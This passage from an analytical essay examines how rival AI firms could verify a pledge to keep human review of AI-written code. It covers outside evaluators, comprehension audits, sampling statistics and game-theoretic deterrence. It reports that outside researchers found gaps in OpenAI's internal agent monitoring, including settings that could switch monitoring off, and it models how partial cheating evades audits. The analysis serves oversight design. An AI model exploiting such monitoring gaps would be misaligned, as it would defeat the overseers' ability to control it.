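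Anthropic's arrangement sounds broader, but Accenture is less independent of the company it evaluates. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and had already announced a business partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. One of their minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies. Accenture doesn't appear to meet this condition. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and it was also discussing an arrangement under which METR would use its own funding.

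### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that carried out the investigation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

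The researchers' public statements concern OpenAI's promise about evaluators. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked his colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

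These accounts could both be true, since the researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule and also been right that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Either way, an engineer at OpenAI deciding how frankly to talk to an evaluator now has reason to consider what happened to three former colleagues.

### What an employee's access would reveal

If OpenAI kept Altman's promise in full, an evaluator could learn much of what the five firms need to know. The evaluator could read the approval records, sit beside the engineers, and find any Slack message in which a manager told everyone to clear the queue by six. Over several months, the engineers would probably stop acting differently because they were being watched. An evaluator who asked a different engineer each day to explain what she had just approved would soon know whether the firm's reviews were generally real.

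For three weeks in the summer trial, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher studying the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. No outsider could have discovered any of this by testing a released model, so inside access can expose the kind of setting that Firm A might change between inspections.

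But evaluators can also run out of time to read what agents produce. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days on site. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, notes in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the researchers had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they wrote had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An evaluator at Firm A who relied on an AI summary of 50,000 approvals would be in much the same position as the engineers who gave those approvals.

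OpenAI's present terms would block much of the rest. Suppose Apollo's agreement did cover human review, and an engineer told Apollo that nobody on her team read the changes. Apollo could not publish her claim unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which would be a useful warning. But it would be difficult to establish the claim independently, because a change can leave the same record whether it was read carefully or not at all. Accenture's access might be enough if it is as broad as Anthropic describes.

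### Secrets and suspicious rivals

Giving evaluators better access also makes it easier for them to steal information. An evaluator who judges whether an engineer understood a data filter has to see the filter, and with it part of the firm's method for training models. AI companies worry that evaluators will take such information to competitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. During the summer trial, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers were not free to disclose what it had removed.

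This trade-off between transparency and security affects every kind of arms control, but it is particularly awkward for human oversight. An inspector who counts chips learns little about how to build a model. For some tests of finished models, the evaluator can keep the questions secret from the company. In one case described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It is much harder to check whether an engineer understood some code without discussing the code with her.

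A report can inform the public without revealing a firm's secrets. A regulator may see more, and Chan and colleagues accept that some of their metrics may be too sensitive to share with anyone except governments or auditors. A regulator can also fine a firm that lies. A rival has neither the records nor the power to punish a false statement, and it must consider that the firm may have chosen a friendly evaluator or removed important evidence. If one of the five firms is Chinese, it is unlikely to keep its own engineers reading every change just because a consultancy paid by its American competitor says the competitor is keeping its commitment.

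The five firms could instead choose the evaluators jointly, or each firm could nominate one to work at the other four. Accenture plans to work with other AI developers besides Anthropic, so an evaluator with several clients is realistic. This arrangement would do the most to convince Firm A's rivals, but it would also make Firm A the most nervous about its secrets, because it would have to admit someone its competitors had chosen and show that person its data filters.

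Even an evaluator whom everyone trusts would find it hard to prove that something is not happening. A single unreviewed change that went into training is enough to show that Firm A broke its promise, but to show that the firm kept it, the evaluator has to rule out such changes everywhere, including at a subsidiary or a contractor. Suppose the firm's records cover 90% of its agents' work, a figure within the range that METR and Redwood estimated for monitoring at OpenAI. Even if the evaluator checks all of those records, questions the engineers and finds every review in order, the agents responsible for the other 10% could still have rewritten the data filters.

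## Partial cheating and the number of checks it takes to find it

An evaluator can't read all 50,000 changes that Firm A's agents make in a month, so she has to check a sample and judge the rest by it. The sample size she needs depends on how much work the firm leaves unreviewed and on how often engineers at an honest firm fail to understand work they meant to review properly.

### Announced, secret and unplanned

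A firm can drop a safety promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February it released a version without that pledge. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* in The Indian Express, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

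Anthropic explained its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

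People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this made later coordination harder. But he thanks it for admitting the change in advance.

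Either way, nobody needed an inspector to find out, because Anthropic keeps a public list of the policy's versions, most with the changes marked. The detection lag was therefore zero. The policy was also never a commitment in the five firms' sense, since Anthropic had not exchanged it for promises from its rivals.

In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The announcement doesn't prove that the company waits the 14 days, and only someone with access to its internal records can tell whether it does.

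When a firm defects secretly, it publishes no new text for its rivals to read.

Review can also decline without anyone deciding that it should, because agents produce more work for the same engineers to check. Chan and colleagues note that the faster pace may also make people careless. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers learning a new programming library understood it less well if they used AI.

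Drift breaks the five firms' promise just as deliberate skipping does, because unread code goes into the next model in both cases. Rivals would presumably be more forgiving of drift. But an auditor who finds that an engineer can't explain a data filter doesn't learn from this whether a manager told her not to read it.

### What a firm gains by skipping 5%

If Firm A skips review altogether, it saves more than 8,000 hours of engineers' time a month. If it skips review for only 5% of its changes, it saves about 420 hours, the working time of two or three engineers, which seems a small reward for breaking an agreement.

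The gain in speed can be larger than that share, however, because some reviews hold up far more work than others. If every experiment at the firm is waiting for one change to the training code, a two-day delay in reviewing that change slows the firm more than a hundred slow reviews of minor corrections. A firm that skips only the reviews that hold up the most work could therefore gain much of the speed it would get from skipping them all.

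Meanwhile the evidence against it becomes much weaker. Engineers have properly reviewed the other 47,500 changes and can explain them. An inspector who picks ten changes at random has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Research on verification often leaves this problem out. Baker and colleagues assume that a violator will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it, and for simplicity they ignore the possibility that it could combine smaller violations across several routes. This is reasonable for a forbidden training run, which needs a great deal of compute in any case, but a firm can skip as little review of AI-written code as it likes.

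### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for checking whether people understand AI-written work. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

The auditors sample *contributions*, which are meaningful units of research such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the firm trains its models. One contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it an AI system did.

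Auditors would work inside the firm for an extended period, with broad access and the expertise of the firm's own specialists. Mowshowitz says companies have not yet granted such access in full. The auditors would study the code and records of a contribution without telling the team, then call the team to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, at too short notice for anyone to learn the material from scratch. The engineers could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions about it. They would have to explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it might fail, and to disclose any answers they learned only after finishing it. No one person would have to know everything, as long as someone could answer on each important aspect. The team would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

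An invented example in the proposal shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built a system that runs many versions of an experiment and automatically passes on the best model. The team leader describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the system excludes it from the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished model could rank first. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, although its members had reviewed every change and the review times looked normal.

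After a failure, the firm must pause development of the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team has repaired the gap and the auditors have confirmed the repair. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release work, and the firm must withdraw affected releases. But the engineers face no discipline, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

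The design is sensible, but nobody has tried it at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. An audit of a whole contribution may also miss small omissions, because a team that left three of three hundred changes unread could probably still explain the important parts and pass.

### How many audits find at least one failure?

Suppose nobody at a firm has reviewed a share *f* of its contributions. Suppose also that an unreviewed contribution always fails its audit and a reviewed one always passes. If the auditors choose at random, one audit finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − f. The chance that *n* independent audits all find nothing is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance *P* of at least one failure is:

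P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 5% of the work is unreviewed and the other firms want a 90% chance of finding some of it, then n = ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.95) = 2.303 ÷ 0.0513 = 44.9, which rounds up to 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the same figure in their table. They calculate that 14 audits would give an even chance and 90 would give a 99% chance. If a quarter of the work would fail, a 99% chance takes only 17 audits, and they suggest 17 as a modest budget for three months. At that rate, 45 audits would take about eight months.

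The size of the firm hardly matters as long as the auditors examine only a small part of its work. Forty-five audits detect cheating about as well in a firm with 50,000 contributions as in one with 5,000, just as an opinion poll of a large country doesn't need many more respondents than a poll of a small one.

Random sampling works badly, though, when only a few items matter. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) considers audits in which each item has a 10% chance of selection. Such an audit would catch at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but would catch a single bad item only 10% of the time. If Firm A left five of its 50,000 monthly changes unread, inspectors would have to examine more than 18,000 changes for a 90% chance of including one of the five. The unread changes could all be routine, but even one could be serious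 if it disabled a safety test.

The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every unreviewed contribution they examine. If they recognise only half, perhaps because clever engineers can work out good answers on the spot, the effective share falls from 5% to 2.5% and the number of audits needed roughly doubles, to 91.

### When honest firms fail too

So far, a single failed check has been enough to expose a cheat, which makes sense when inspectors are looking for something unambiguous. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies similar sampling to a search for nuclear warheads on satellites. If an inspection gives a suspicious reading, inspectors can look for a gamma-ray afterglow in a second inspection to rule out a false positive.

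A second comprehension audit can't do that, because the engineers will have studied the code since the first one. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want appeals to rely mainly on the original meeting. Honest firms will also sometimes fail, because the engineer who understood a component may have left, or a tired reviewer may have missed how it handled an unusual case.

Nobody has measured how often an honest firm's contributions would fail an audit. If the rate were 10%, to pick a figure for illustration, 45 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Rivals who took one failure as proof of cheating would then accuse nearly every honest firm audited this way.

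The rivals instead have to test whether a firm fails more often than an honest one would. Say a cheating firm fails 15% of its audits. If all its unreviewed work fails and 10% of its reviewed work does, it leaves about 5.6% of its contributions unreviewed, almost the same share as the firm in the previous calculation. The rivals want to accuse an honest firm no more than 5% of the time and catch a cheating one 90% of the time.

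1. In n audits, an honest firm fails 0.10n times on average. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90 × n), or 0.300√n.
2. The rivals draw an alarm line above that average. To keep false alarms to 5%, they put it 1.645 standard deviations higher, at 0.10n + 1.645 × 0.300√n.
3. The cheating firm fails 0.15n times on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85 × n), or 0.357√n. For it to cross the line 90% of the time, its average has to lie 1.282 of its own standard deviations above the line.
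4. The gap between the two averages, 0.05n, must therefore equal (1.645 × 0.300 + 1.282 × 0.357) × √n, which is 0.951√n.
5. Dividing both sides by 0.05√n gives √n = 19.0, so n is about 360.

In 360 audits, the honest firm would fail about 36 times and the cheating firm about 54 times, and the alarm would be raised at 46 failures. Dropping the assumption that honest firms never fail raises the number of audits needed from 45 to 360, which would take more than five years at 17 audits a quarter.

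The same steps give the numbers for other failure rates:

| Cheating firm's failure rate | Excess over an honest firm | Audits needed | Time at 17 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 percentage points | About 30 | 5 months |
| 20% | 10 points | About 100 | 18 months |
| 15% | 5 points | About 360 | Over 5 years |
| 12.5% | 2.5 points | About 1,350 | About 20 years |

These approximations are slightly low for small samples. An exact calculation for the 30% firm gives 33 audits, with the alarm set at seven failures.

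The number of audits needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess, so halving the excess nearly quadruples the audits. This is because the excess is the gap between the averages in step 4, and solving for n squares that gap while the other terms change little. This favours partial cheating. A firm that cuts its unreviewed share from about 22% to 5.6% gives up perhaps three quarters of what it gained, but its rivals need twelve times as many audits to catch it.

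Even 360 audits may be too few, because the calculation assumes that everyone knows the honest rate is 10%. If auditors had to learn it by comparing Firm A with one other firm they believed to be honest, they would need about 750 audits at each. Checking several firms also makes a false alarm more likely. If all five firms are honest and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Reducing that to 5% would mean reducing each firm's chance to about 1%, which takes about 530 audits per firm.

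The firms could write a maximum failure rate into the agreement, say 10% of audits, and treat anything above it as a breach. They would then not need to know the honest rate, but they would still need just as many audits to distinguish 10% from 15%. A firm that would honestly fail only 4% of the time could also leave about 6% of its work unreviewed without exceeding the limit.

However, 17 audits a quarter is only an illustration, and the firms could pay for more. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two auditors three months and about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to its work. At that pace, four pairs of auditors could do 360 audits in about a year. A firm that spends billions on research could easily afford this. Finding the auditors would be harder, since each needs to know as much as the firm's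 own specialists. Auditors could also run out of work to sample. If Firm A's 50,000 monthly changes make up 250 contributions, 360 audits would cover everything it did for six weeks.

The larger numbers of audits matter only to someone who has to decide whether a firm is cheating, such as a rival considering whether to abandon its own restraint. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits mainly to detect a widespread loss of understanding. For that purpose 45 audits may be plenty, and a single failure is useful by itself, because a team that can't explain its work has to stop and repair the gap whatever the cause.

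### What happened to review in open-source AI projects

The 10% figure is invented, but ordinary software teams do skip reviews without breaking a promise to anyone. Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations that develop AI openly on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

In early 2024, more than a fifth of the changes that ordinary contributors added to the main code had no formal review by another person. We can't infer from this how many comprehension audits those teams would have failed, because an author who wrote every line of a change may understand it without a reviewer.

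By June 2026, the results varied with who had submitted the change. In the table, a "high-volume account" had at least 300 changes accepted in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues treat these accounts as automated but did not check whether they used AI.

| Type of change, June 2026 | Share reviewed by another person | Same share, with projects weighted by contributors | Reviewers' comments per thousand lines, compared with early 2024 |
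|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78.8% | 78.2% | 46% |
| AI use detected | 71.2% | 78.1% | 36% |
| High-volume account | 19.8% | 43.9% | 20% |

All three figures in the last column use early-2024 changes by ordinary contributors as the baseline. High-volume accounts already received fewer comments at that time.

People reviewed AI-assisted changes nearly eight percentage points less often than other changes when projects are weighted by their number of changes, but the gap vanishes when they are weighted by their number of regular contributors. A few very busy projects probably account for the gap, and reviewers in a typical project may treat both kinds of change alike. The review rate for high-volume accounts is also not as low in projects that were active throughout the study, where it was 43.6% in June.

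The fall in comments is more consistent. Reviewers left less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, a drop far too large to be chance. But the average reviewed change also grew, from about 370 lines to about 600, or 770 with AI. Comments per reviewed change fell only by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1, with or without AI. Reviewers were apparently saying slightly less about each change, while each change contained much more code. Some of the extra lines may not have needed much comment, because the count includes automatically generated files.

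A comment is also a poor measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add. The researchers could detect AI use only if it left a trace, so some of the "no AI" changes must have involved it. Companies that build leading models privately may review their code differently from open-source projects.

Still, the data show how review can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. The review rate for ordinary changes without detected AI was about the same in June 2026 as in early 2024. But the share of accepted changes from high-volume accounts grew from about 5% to 15%, and people reviewed few of those changes. Across all three types, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from 76% to about 68%. If that happened at one of the five firms, its failure rate in audits might well rise by several points, and its rivals could mistake the rise for secret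 cheating. The honest failure rate would also keep changing while the auditors tried to measure it.

### Looking where trouble is likely

A tax office gets more from its inspections by picking suspicious returns than by choosing at random. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want auditors to use warning signs, particularly when failures are rare. In their invented example, the auditors chose the team because its output had tripled while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. Other signs could include how long engineers look at the agents' work or how often they question it.

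Using warning signs to choose which contributions to audit can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. If 5% of a firm's contributions are unreviewed, auditors who sample at random need 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding one. If warning signs lead them to a group in which 25% are unreviewed, they need only nine.

The improvement is smaller once honest firms can fail, because overworked honest teams show the same warning signs. Suppose contributions with these signs fail 25% of the time at an honest firm and 40% at a cheating one. Telling the two apart takes about 80 audits, or 14 months at 17 a quarter. That is much faster than five years, but it works only if the auditors know that 25% is normal for contributions of this kind. They could learn that only by auditing similar work at firms they already trusted.

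Nobody has yet shown that the signs predict failures, and auditors need access to internal data to check most of them. Bodkin and colleagues also warn that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding. Even if nothing in the rest of the firm looks suspicious, the auditors can't conclude that it is sound, especially if, as Baker and colleagues assume, a violator cheats where it is least likely to be caught.

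Targeting has another advantage that the calculations leave out, because auditors who look closely at one team may come across direct evidence, such as a manager's written instruction to stop reviewing. One such message would be stronger evidence of intent than hundreds of grades. If the cause is drift, however, there is no instruction to find, and a careful cheat may not have written one down.

Bodkin and colleagues would keep some audits random, so that auditors can follow the trend across the whole firm, and would report them separately from the targeted ones. With a small budget, targeting leaves few random audits. If auditors use 12 of their 17 audits each quarter on suspicious work, they have five left, or 20 random audits a year. On average, a firm with a 10% failure rate would fail two of those, and a firm with a 15% rate would fail three.

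## Whether the threat of retaliation can hold the agreement together

Auditors could need more than five years to expose a firm that leaves about 6% of its work unreviewed. Whether that is too slow depends on how much the firm gains in the meantime and how much it loses once its rivals find out. If no court or regulator enforces the agreement, the main risk to the firm is that its rivals may stop complying too.

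Game theorists model this kind of bargain as a *repeated game*, in which the same parties choose again and again whether to keep their word and can base each choice on what the others did before. In the strictest trigger strategy, the five firms drop their reviewers for good once they detect a defection. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the field's general result, the folk theorem, always holds for two players who discount the future. If the two are patient enough, they can sustain any bargain that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. But players also have to see what the others did, and firms in an AI race may lack both the patience and the information.

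### The longest delay that still deters

Suppose each firm receives one of three payoffs a year, in arbitrary units:

- **c = 3** while every firm keeps its reviewers
- **d = 5** while it alone has secretly dropped them
- **p = 1** after the agreement has collapsed and nobody reviews anything

The discount rate, r, measures how quickly later payoffs lose their value. It combines ordinary impatience, such as an interest rate, with the yearly chance that somebody wins the race and the agreement stops mattering. Because r is a rate rather than a probability, it can exceed 1. If interest is negligible, the race lasts a year on average at r = 1 and six months at r = 2.

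Now suppose the other firms discover a defection after exactly T years and drop their own reviewers at once.

1. Keeping the promise for ever is worth c ÷ r today.
2. The defector receives d a year until discovery and p a year afterwards. This is worth [d − (d − p)e^(−rT)] ÷ r today, where e^(−rT) is the present value of one unit due in T years.
3. Honesty pays at least as well if c ≥ d − (d − p)e^(−rT).
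4. Solving for T gives the longest detection lag at which defection does not pay:

T = (1/r) × ln[(d − p) ÷ (d − c)]

With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(4 ÷ 2) = 0.693, so the agreement can hold with a lag of up to 6.9 years at r = 0.1, 8.3 months at r = 1 and 4.2 months at r = 2. Textbooks usually give the same condition for a game played in rounds, as *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) does for an experiment in which people play against AI systems. In that version, players must value the next round at least (d − c) ÷ (d − p) times as much as the present one. With these payoffs, that fraction is one half.

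The payoffs are invented, but doubling r halves the tolerable lag for any payoffs. An agreement that works while the firms expect a long race can therefore fail once they expect the race to end soon, even if the inspectors and rules stay the same.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar limit in a more detailed model of two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its models, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's progress stays hidden until it releases the model, after a fixed lag. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety research, however short the lag. If the risk is high, they can sustain it with any lag, because neither wants to race. At intermediate risk, they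 can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states instead of firms, finds a related threshold, with a leading state pausing if it would lose enough in a catastrophe compared with what it could gain by racing alone.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lag ends when the firm releases its new model and everyone sees what it can do. A release doesn't show whether anyone read the code, so the lag could be much longer when a firm breaks a promise of human review.

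### Random detection and small defections

A leak or a lucky audit can expose a firm at any time, so treating detection as random is more realistic. Let q be the average rate of detection per year.

1. The defector receives d a year until discovery, and then p a year, worth p ÷ r. Together this is worth (d + qp ÷ r) ÷ (r + q) today.
2. Honesty pays at least as well if c ÷ r is no smaller than that.
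3. Multiplying out gives:

q ≥ r(d − c) ÷ (c − p)

With the payoffs above, q must be at least r. At r = 1, the other firms must detect a defection within a year on average. This is looser than the fixed limit of 8.3 months because random discovery sometimes comes early, and an early discovery lowers the defector's payoff more than an equally late one raises it.

A firm can also take only a share x of the gain, receiving c + x(d − c) a year. If every unread change has the same small chance of exposing the firm, for example because an employee might report it, halving the cheating roughly halves both the gain and the rate of detection. A detection rate high enough to deter full defection therefore also deters smaller defections.

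Audits work differently when honest firms sometimes fail too, because a firm that cheats half as much takes about four times as long to catch. The rate of detection is then qx², where q is the rate for a full defection. Honesty pays only if qx²(c − p) ≥ rx(d − c), which means that every defection smaller than this pays:

x = r(d − c) ÷ [q(c − p)]

Suppose r = 1 and q = 4, so that the others take three months on average to catch a firm that drops all its reviewers. Any defection that takes less than 25% of the full gain is then profitable. Doubling the audits halves this threshold, but no amount of auditing brings it to zero. But even the most profitable defection, which takes about 12% of the gain, is worth only about 4% more to the firm than honesty.

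The table applies the formula to the earlier audit figures, assuming r = 1 and a gain proportional to the share of work the firm leaves unreviewed. It compares the time auditors need with the longest fixed lag that would deter cheating on that scale.

| Share of work unreviewed | Time auditors need, at 17 audits a quarter | Longest lag that deters | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 5 months | 20 months | No |
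| 11% | 18 months | 28 months | No |
| 5.6% | Over 5 years | 35 months | Yes |
| 2.8% | About 20 years | 43 months | Yes |

At r = 2 the lags in the third column halve, and a firm also gains by leaving 11% of its work unreviewed. The assumption about the gain also favors the auditors, because a firm that skips only the reviews holding up its most important experiments might get half of the full gain while leaving 5.6% of its work unreviewed. A lag of more than 13 months would not deter that firm, and the auditors still need more than five years.

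### Punishing bad luck

The calculations so far assume that nobody retaliates against an innocent firm. Economists dropped this assumption long ago in their work on cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Each member can gain by secretly offering a discount. The others may notice only that they are losing customers, which also happens when nobody has cheated.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated the enforcement of price-fixing agreements as a problem of information. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each discount, a seller who offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out, and one who offers it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that sellers would keep to the agreed price with small buyers but cheat with a few large ones. By the same reasoning, a party that wanted to cheat on an agreement to keep humans in the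 loop would do better to skip a few reviews where it gains a lot by doing so than to skip many routine ones.

If the other sellers don't hear of a discount, they have to infer it from their own sales. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but after 400 losses in 1,000 rounds he should suspect the die. Playing more rounds makes his conclusion more reliable but costs him money if the die is unfair.

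Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel could police itself despite this uncertainty. The companies limit their output as long as the market price stays above a certain level. If the price falls below it, they all compete freely for a fixed period and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war is caused by a fall in demand. The companies know this but have to carry out the punishment anyway, because if they excused a low price whenever they believed everyone had been honest, cheating would become safe.

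False alarms add up quickly. Suppose each of the five AI firms has a 1% chance each month of triggering an alarm even though it has kept its promise. The chance of at least one alarm is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9% a month. An agreement that ends at the first alarm has a 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, chance of lasting two years. With two firms the chance would be 62%, and with ten only 9%.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the agreement will probably collapse anyway, a defector has less to lose by destroying it. If false alarms occur at a yearly rate f, whether or not anyone is cheating, the longest tolerable lag becomes:

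T = [1 ÷ (r + f)] × ln[(d − p) ÷ (d − c)]

For the five firms, f is about 0.6 a year, which has the following effect:

| Discount rate | Longest lag without false alarms | Longest lag with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 6.9 years | 12 months |
| r = 1 | 8.3 months | 5.2 months |
| r = 2 | 4.2 months | 3.2 months |

Patient firms lose the most, because their agreement depended on a long future that the false alarms take away.

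The firms could instead wait for stronger evidence and retaliate only when the same firm triggers alarms in two consecutive months. If false alarms are independent, this raises the chance that the agreement survives two years from 30% to about 99%. But if a cheating firm triggers an alarm in half of all months, the others would take six months on average to act, instead of two. Independence is also doubtful, because an honest firm whose engineers are falling behind with their reviews may trigger false alarms two months in a row for the same reason.

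Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that faster reporting can make cooperation harder when the evidence is noisy and the interest rate is low. If partners see each other's actions clearly, faster reporting helps, just as more patience does. Partners who receive a year's noisy evidence at once can limit punishment to years that look bad as a whole. With monthly reports, they have to react to much weaker evidence, and a partner who sees that the year has started well may decide that it can cheat without making the whole year look bad. This is a reason to wait for better evidence in a slow race. At r = 1 or r = 2, however, the five firms can't wait a year, because the delay alone would make defection worthwhile.

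*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar trade-off. It shows that players can sustain cooperation despite imperfect evidence by running a statistical test on one another's behaviour before they punish anyone, but again only if they are patient enough.

### When each firm has different evidence

In the cartel that Green and Porter described, every member sees the same market price, but AI firms may each have different information. Suppose an engineer at Firm A tells a friend at Firm B that her team has stopped reading changes. If Firm B drops its own reviewers in response and Firms C, D and E find out, Firm B will look to them like the first firm to defect, because they don't know about the conversation. Firm B may therefore decide not to retaliate, which leaves Firm A unpunished.

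In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that parties facing this problem can often restore cooperation by regularly announcing what they have seen and basing punishments on the combined reports. The difficulty is getting them to report honestly. With three or more parties, the rules can in principle use each party's reports only to decide how the others fare, so nobody gains by lying. This is hard to arrange if the only punishment is for everyone to abandon human review, because then every report affects the party that makes it.

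Pooling evidence can still help a great deal. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers share 100 customers. A seller who cheats can increase its sales by about half without arousing suspicion if each rival looks only at its own customers, but by less than 30% if all nine rivals combine their information. Stigler adds that pooling becomes expensive as the group grows, and that a company contributing information may also be cheating.

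The evidence also has to show which firm broke the agreement. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) proves that sufficiently patient players can cooperate on the basis of noisy public evidence if one player's deviation leaves a different pattern from another's. Separate audits of the five firms would meet this condition, but a general acceleration in AI progress would not, because any of the firms could have caused it. A joint inspectorate that published a result for each firm would make the evidence both public and specific to each firm, although the firms would have to trust the inspectors with their secrets.

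### Would the others carry out the threat?

In the simple model, the other firms drop their reviewers as soon as they discover a defection, which lets more unread code into their own models. A firm that signed the agreement because it feared unread code may prefer to keep its reviewers and accept falling behind. If Firm A expects that, the threat doesn't deter it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause AI development. When one discovers that the other has secretly continued, it restarts its own programme only if the strategic position it can recover is worth more than the added cost and risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main example, the recovered position is worth 1.2 units and the added cost and risk come to 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. Gan then substitutes the much higher risks of a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which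 a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first the leading country would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

Threatening to join a race can therefore be least effective when the race is most frightening. Fudenberg and Koh find that high risk sustains restraint without any threat, but their model and Gan's make different assumptions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's progress determines the risk, so a firm that races alone from a tie faces the same danger as two firms racing together. Gan assumes that a firm can face less danger racing alone than racing against a rival, and that it can gain by continuing even if its rival is too frightened to follow.

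The other four firms could respond in ways that don't endanger their own models, such as asking a government to fine Firm A or claiming a deposit that Firm A paid when it signed. But someone would then have to judge the evidence and collect the money, so the agreement would no longer be self-enforcing.

The number of firms also affects how well retaliation works. In an agreement between two firms, the innocent one can direct its retaliation at the cheat. If one of five firms cheats and the other four drop their reviewers in response, those four also start racing one another, and each may hope that another firm will respond first.

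### Can the others catch up?

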